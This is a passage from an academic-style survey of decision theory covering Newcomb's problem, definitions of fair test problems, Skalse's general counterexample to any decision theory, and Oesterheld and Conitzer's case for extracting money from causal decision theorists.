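The record is more useful when a player's choice is no evidence about her circumstances. Wells's first version of his game has only the coin and the box, with no predictor or light. People who take the box for free gain $1,000 a game on average, and people who pay $3,000 for it lose $2,000. The ranking is the same under all three groupings, so a player who has been paying can learn from her losses that she should stop. Before the first game, EDT, CDT and FDT would all have recommended taking the box for free.

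## Payoffs that depend on a theory's own verdict, and which tests are fair, 2003 to 2026

Comparing decision theories by their winnings makes sense only if the problems are possible and don't single out one theory for worse payoffs. Some philosophers deny that Newcomb's problem is possible. Others accept that it is possible and have tried to define which problems are fair tests.

### Is Newcomb's problem well formed?

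Maitzen and Wilson (2003), in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, argue that nobody can solve Newcomb's problem because nobody can understand it. They start with a person who faces the two boxes but doesn't know that the contents depend on a prediction. She should obviously take both, so this isn't yet Newcomb's problem. She must also believe that someone has predicted how many boxes she will take, and to specify that belief we have to say in which circumstances she will take them. They must be circumstances in which she believes that someone has predicted how many boxes she will take, since without that belief she would be back in the first case. But then we have to specify the circumstances for that prediction too, and so on without end.

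Maitzen and Wilson think the regress stops only if "how many boxes you will take" is read as simply meaning "two". The player would then believe that the opaque box is empty, and taking both would be trivially correct. Otherwise a full description of her circumstances would be infinitely long, and no human could grasp it. They find a similar regress in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Their argument may well prove too much, since it makes even this familiar game incomprehensible.

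The regress starts only if the player has to describe all her circumstances to say what the prediction is about. Ordinary predictions don't require this. Suppose a friend writes down what Maria will order at dinner tonight, seals the note in an envelope and tells her about the envelope. Knowing this may affect her order, and a careful friend will allow for that. But he writes only "fish", and Maria can identify the subject of the note as whatever she orders in this restaurant tonight. The player in Newcomb's problem can likewise believe that someone has predicted how many boxes she will take in this room at noon. That belief is finite and leaves open whether the prediction was one box or two.

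Maitzen and Wilson also consider a version that gives the player conditional probabilities and never mentions a prediction. They reply that a rational player gives no probability to taking one box unless she accepts that the million is likely if she does. They add that she can accept this only if the conditional probability exists, which requires her to already give one-boxing some probability. Each belief does depend on the other, but she can adopt both at once. For example, she can consistently give each choice a probability of .5, and give the million a probability of .99 if she takes one box and .01 if she takes both.

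Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, thinks the regress is a symptom of a more familiar paradox. Maitzen and Wilson had compared Newcomb's problem to the liar sentence, "This sentence is false", which on one view only seems to mean something. Slezak answers that the liar sentence is paradoxical because it is meaningful and appears to be both true and false. He derives a similar paradox from the premises that the player chooses the opposite of whatever the demon predicts and that the demon predicts whatever the player chooses. Together they imply "I choose the opposite of whatever I choose." He concludes that Newcomb's problem has no right answer.

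Slezak's conclusion follows from his premises, but the first premise isn't part of Newcomb's problem. A player who takes one box when the demon predicted one doesn't satisfy it, and neither does a player who takes both when he predicted both. Even a player who hopes for the full $1,001,000, which she can get only if the demon is wrong, doesn't satisfy it, because she would take both boxes whatever he had predicted. The premise does fit the agent whom the rules exclude from the transparent-box game, because she sees the prediction and does the opposite. The contradiction Slezak found therefore applies only to this unusual kind of player.

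Slezak himself describes a way to run the experiment, using electrical activity in the brain that begins about 400 milliseconds before a person is conscious of deciding to act. Scalp electrodes would feed this activity to a computer, which would use it to fill the box or leave it empty before the subject consciously decides. He says this would give the subject exactly the same choice problem. But if people could choose at such a machine and collect their winnings, the problem can't be contradictory. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, also defends the problem's legitimacy against Slezak and Maitzen and Wilson.

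The charge of circularity is stronger against Lewis's imaginary predictor who pays for V-irrational choices, because EDT's verdict on a choice depends on whether he will pay for it, which itself depends on that verdict. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's terms refer only to boxes, not to a theory's verdict.

### Three definitions of a fair problem

A problem can be consistent and still be a bad test, as in Greene's case of the demon who kills followers of CDT. It is hard to find a rule that excludes the demon without also excluding every problem in which some theory does badly.

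In a "decision-determined" problem, as Yudkowsky (2010) defines it in *Timeless Decision Theory*, the mechanism that produces the payoffs may depend on only one property of the agent, the sort of choice she makes in a decision she definitely faces at some point in the story. It may not depend on her reasoning, genes or age. A predictor who hates a certain theory and leaves the box empty for all its followers fails this test. Everyone should take both boxes against him, since the million doesn't depend on anyone's choice.

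Past results can't establish that a problem is decision-determined. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, everyone on record who chose a certain vaccine was ill for a month, but only because they all happened to have the same genotype. People with a different genotype would have been ill for a day after the same vaccine, so the outcome depended on genes as well as the choice.

Newcomb's problem is decision-determined if the predictor treats people who toss a coin like everyone else. Nozick's original predictor doesn't treat them that way. The problem isn't in the narrower class that Yudkowsky calls "action-determined", where the mechanism can depend only on actions the agent has already taken. He thinks CDT is the right theory for that class and that no other procedure can outperform it there. A causal theorist could therefore define fair problems as action-determined ones and dismiss Newcomb's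 problem as unfair. Yudkowsky answers that people often have some ability to guess what others will do, from a blush or a stutter, and that it is no use objecting that real life is unfair.

Yudkowsky also describes an agent called Gloria, whom he constructed to be optimal on the wider class of decision-determined problems. She knows the mechanism, works out which sort of choice leads to the best payoff, and makes that choice. No other agent can systematically do better on these problems, but Yudkowsky acknowledges that this doesn't show she is more rational than a follower of CDT.

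Yudkowsky and Soares later informally defined a problem as fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. This excludes problems in which a mind reader pays people for following EDT or for what they would do in some other problem.

Greene calls a problem "theory-extensional" if its conditions for reward and punishment make no essential reference to the agent's decision theory, and "theory-intensional" otherwise. Newcomb's problem is theory-extensional, because its predictor rewards a predicted choice of one box, not irrationality as such. Greene compares theory-intensional problems to a drug trial in which someone poisons all the patients who get the treatment but none who get the placebo.

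Applied to the kinds of reward condition that a predictor might use, these definitions give different results:

| The prize depends on | Decision-determined? | Fair for Yudkowsky and Soares? | Theory-extensional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A predicted act | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What the agent would do if she saw certain things | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| A theory's verdict | Yes, if it is the same for every agent | Yes | Yes |
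| The agent's motive | No | No | Yes |
| The agent's procedure | No | No | No |

The second row is unclear for decision-determined problems because the mechanism may refer only to decisions that the agent definitely faces. Someone who finds the transparent box empty never has to choose in front of a full one, and a hitchhiker whom the driver leaves in the desert never has to decide whether to pay. Yet Yudkowsky wants his approach to cover the hitchhiker, at least if the driver is an ideal predictor. To include that case, he would have to let the mechanism refer to choices that the agent would make if it faced them.

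Greene's definition allows a predictor who looks at motives, because two visitors who follow the same decision theory can leave a form blank for different reasons, and the predictor can tell them apart without referring to their theory. A predictor who looks at how the visitors decide, however, is referring to their theory, in Greene's broad sense of the word.

The third row covers Lewis's impossible predictor, and none of the definitions clearly excludes it. The definitions forbid or restrict references to the agent and her theory, but in this case a theory helps to set the payoffs whether or not the agent follows it. Yudkowsky and Soares noticed a similar case, in which someone who has a copy of an FDT agent punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses, while followers of other theories may win. They consider this intuitively unfair. They would compare the FDT agent's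 results with those of a CDT agent in a game built around a copy of the CDT agent, but they don't know how to construct such counterparts in general.

### A problem for any theory

Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, shows how to build a problem of this kind against any theory X. The agent may take one of two boxes. The transparent box contains $1,000. The opaque box is empty if X permits taking it in this problem, and contains $2,000 otherwise. The agent knows these rules.

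Skalse assumes that X always permits at least one act, so there are three possible verdicts:

| X permits | Opaque box contains | A follower of X gets | Someone else could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

Suppose a theory Y recommends the other box whenever X permits only one, so that Y's followers get $1,000 more than X's. If X permits either box, Y requires the transparent one. Some followers of X will take that box too and do equally well, but X also permits them to take the empty box. Following X therefore does not guarantee that nobody does better. One could add a rule to X for choosing between permitted boxes, but the recipe would produce a new problem for the amended theory.

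Skalse infers that, if these problems are fair, no theory can do at least as well as every other theory in all fair problems. The argument doesn't require Y to be a good theory in general. Y could agree with X everywhere else.

The person who fills the boxes only has to work out what X permits, which must be possible if people can use X at all. He doesn't need to predict anything about the agent, or know who she is or which theory she follows, so doubts about whether anyone can forecast human choices don't affect the problem. A follower of X also can't say that the others had better opportunities, as two-boxers say of one-boxers, because the boxes contain the same amounts for everyone.

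### Skalse's three responses

One response is that the problem is unfair. Skalse looks for a principle that would exclude it but finds no obvious one. The agent can win, since the better box is available to her. Her payoff depends only on which box she takes, not directly on the theory she follows.

Another is that followers of X and Y don't face the same problem. Skalse distinguishes three ways in which two decision situations can be equivalent:

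- They are physically equivalent if the states, the acts, their consequences and the utilities are the same.
- They are experientially equivalent if the agents observe the same things before choosing.
- They are epistemically equivalent if the agents give the same probability to every proposition when they choose.

Followers of X and Y face physically and experientially equivalent situations. But if they know which theories they follow, they assign different probabilities to what is in the box given each act, so their situations are not epistemically equivalent. If a fair comparison requires epistemic equivalence, Y has not outperformed X in the same problem.

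Skalse thinks this could be a satisfactory answer, but it also applies to Newcomb's problem. An EDT follower and a CDT follower who each know their own theory can predict their choices and infer what is in the opaque box. They too would face different problems, so nobody could compare their winnings. Ahmed used a similar point about evidence to defend EDT in Wells's game, and Weatherson replied that this point would also undermine the argument from riches.

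The last response is that X is right to recommend the transparent box. Its followers get $1,000 that way and would get nothing if it recommended the other box. But followers of Y are presumably also right to take the $2,000. The rational choice in a given situation would then depend on which theory the agent already follows. Skalse doesn't see how to make sense of this and suspects it amounts to saying that the two agents face different problems.

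This last response is close to how FDT reasons. If X is FDT and the agent follows it, she reasons that if her procedure outputs "opaque", the opaque box is empty and she gets nothing, while if it outputs "transparent", she gets $1,000. So she takes the transparent box. She can know in advance that she will do this, and therefore that the opaque box contains $2,000. She still leaves it, which violates MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs. A follower of CDT who knows what FDT recommends takes the $2,000.

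### An EDT agent who knows what EDT recommends

Skalse doesn't work through the problem for a particular theory. The following analysis for EDT is not in the paper. Let r be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full, given that she takes it. Then

V(transparent) = $1,000

V(opaque) = r × $2,000

and EDT permits taking the opaque box if r is at least .5. By the rules, that box is therefore full if r is below .5 and empty otherwise.

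Suppose first that she hasn't yet worked out what EDT recommends. She trusts herself to follow it, and thinks that if she took the opaque box, there would be a 95 per cent chance that EDT permitted this. The box would be empty if EDT permitted taking it, so r is .05 and the opaque box is worth $100 to her. EDT therefore permits only the transparent box. If she takes it without thinking further, she gets $1,000, the opaque box contains $2,000, and no contradiction arises.

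Now suppose that she does the calculation before she chooses. She learns that EDT permits only the transparent box, so she becomes certain that the opaque one is full. Her r rises to 1, and EDT tells her to take the opaque box. What happens next depends on which of her probabilities the person filling the boxes used:

- If he used the probabilities she had before the calculation, the box is still full. She follows EDT's new recommendation and leaves with $2,000, which is as much as anyone can get.
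- If he used the probabilities she has when she chooses, an r of 1 means that the box is empty, although she is supposed to know that it is full. The story is contradictory. It is also contradictory if she knows that EDT permits the opaque box, because r is then 0 and EDT forbids taking it.

In the second version, he would also have to forecast her state of mind, so a prediction comes back into the story.

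This difficulty can arise even if her knowledge is uncertain. When r is below .5, the box is full but she thinks it is probably empty. When r is .5 or more, the box is empty, and she gives that at most an even chance. So, supposing she takes the opaque box, she can never be more than 50 per cent confident of what is actually in it. The same holds for a follower of CDT in a problem built against CDT, with her unconditional probability in place of r.

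Lewis's contradiction has a similar source. In his story, the supposition that either choice is V-irrational runs into difficulty even if the subject trusts the predictor only slightly more than a coin toss. In Skalse's problem for EDT, the difficulty begins when the agent is more than half confident of the truth about EDT's verdict. The agent's expectations come from an announcement in Lewis's case and from her own calculation in Skalse's. Either story can be consistent if she lacks the trust or the knowledge.

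This affects how much Skalse's argument shows. A follower of EDT who loses to a follower of Y has missed something that she could in principle deduce. Greene's test assumes that agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think, so it would exclude Skalse's problem after all when the theory under attack is EDT or CDT. The same assumption explains how Yudkowsky could say that nobody outperforms CDT on action-determined problems, although Skalse's problem for CDT seems to be one. Yudkowsky was considering agents who fully know the mechanism, and a follower of CDT can't fully know it here. But the problem still counts against FDT under this assumption, because a follower of FDT can know everything about the boxes and still leave with $1,000.

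### Paying to play

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, accept that every theory does worse than some rival in some problem. They think it is more serious if an agent loses money when she could have walked away without losing anything. This objection doesn't depend on comparing her with agents who follow another theory.

In their example, a seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each. The buyer may purchase one of them or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy, and both of them believe that her prediction is right with probability .75. Whichever box he buys, there is a 25 per cent chance that it contains the money. His average result is

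0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25

so EDT tells him to buy nothing.

CDT holds his beliefs about the boxes fixed while it compares his acts. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy B1 or B2, and p₀ his probability that she predicted he would buy neither. The money is in B1 with probability p₀ + p₂ and in B2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them must be .5 or more. By CDT's calculation, buying that box is worth at least

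0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50

and he buys it. As soon as he has paid, he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty and worth only 75 cents.

A defender of CDT could object that this is a loss only by the evidential calculation, since the buyer expected a gain when he chose. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier decision. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't commit in advance to buying nothing, and he foresees that he will buy a box. On Monday, he expects that purchase to lose him 25 cents on average, so CDT recommends paying the 20 cents. He loses that amount for certain, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

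The seller can still profit if she is right less than 75 per cent of the time. If she can predict which box he buys with probability ½ + ε, she can replace the $3 with an amount between $2 and $2/(1 − 2ε). With 55 per cent accuracy, for example, she could use $2.10. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that plays rock-paper-scissors against people by predicting their moves. After about 2.2 million rounds, it had reportedly won 61 per cent more often than it lost.

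A causal decision theorist might toss a coin to become unpredictable, but if the seller can see the toss and empties the boxes in response, tossing causes a loss and CDT advises against it. He might instead say that CDT often gives different advice at different times. For example, it recommends binding oneself to one-boxing before the prediction and taking both boxes afterwards. But in that example the agent loses her influence over the prediction in between, and Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday.

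They also consider changes to CDT. One requires that an act still look best when the agent supposes he will perform it. None of the buyer's three options passes this test, because if he expects to buy one box, the other looks better, and if he expects to buy neither, both look worth buying. Another change has the buyer follow on Tuesday the plan he would have chosen on Monday. This saves him the 20 cents, but it doesn't help if he has only Tuesday's decision to make. It can also make the advice in Newcomb's problem depend on whether the agent had an earlier, trivial decision to make, such as whether to eat a peppermint.

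A third change works better. The buyer could consider several probability distributions and judge each act by the one that is worst for that act. He would then buy nothing and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer count this as a substantial change and call their example a devastating counterexample to orthodox CDT.

Their case meets all three definitions of fairness in the table, since the payoffs depend only on the buyer's predicted and actual purchases. The case isn't action-determined, so a causal theorist can still exclude it by the rule that excludes Newcomb's problem. Their standard doesn't favour EDT everywhere either. John, the kidnapped man in Isaacs and Levinstein's example, could keep his dollar, but he follows EDT and spends it on making a red light less alarming. FDT tells both John and the buyer to keep their dollars.

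### Should anyone restrict the tests?

Proponents of FDT need to restrict which tests count as fair if they want to say that it does at least as well as its rivals. A recent forum post, *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, defends such a restriction against a critic who had proposed a case called Newcomb's Revenge. A predictor gives a million dollars to people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. The agent can also take $1,000 without affecting whether they get the million. A follower of CDT gets $1,001,000 and a follower of FDT gets $1,000.

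The post responds with Newcomb's Apology, a mirror-image problem in which the predictor gives the million to people who would take one box, so the two results are reversed. If we score theories by adding up their results over all problems and give both cases the same weight, the two cases cancel out. The post argues that the same goes for predictors who pay people directly for following CDT or FDT. That leaves only the fair problems to separate the theories, and FDT does better in many of these.

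One commenter replied that Newcomb's problem is unfair because the predictor punishes people for choosing the act that is most useful in their situation. But no reversed version of the problem would cancel FDT's advantage. If the predictor paid $1 million for taking both boxes, followers of FDT would take both, and everyone would get $1,001,000. Another commenter similarly said that followers of FDT change their choice when one-boxing is clearly a bad decision.

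Skalse's problems do come in pairs. In the problem built against FDT, a follower of FDT gets $1,000 less than a well-informed follower of CDT. In the problem built against CDT, a follower of CDT who doesn't know the verdict can get $1,000 less than a follower of FDT who does. With equal weights these results cancel too, but symmetry doesn't show that the weights should be equal, because they depend on which problems agents are likely to face. The person who fills Skalse's boxes gains nothing whichever box the agent takes, so he has little reason to set up the problem. The seller in Oesterheld and Conitzer's problem makes a profit, which they note gives people an incentive to put followers of CDT in that situation.

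The weights can even change what FDT recommends in a single problem. In the discussion below the post, FDT's defender imagines a small Newcomb's problem with prizes of $1 and $1,000, and a separate game that pays a billion dollars to people who would take both boxes in the small one. The separate game's predictor finds out what people would do by simulating them, and a simulated agent can't tell that she is in a simulation. Taking one box gains her $999 if she is facing the real small problem, while taking both gains her a billion dollars if she is in the simulation. If she cares equally about the results of both games, FDT recommends taking both boxes once she thinks her chance of being in the simulation is more than about one in a million.
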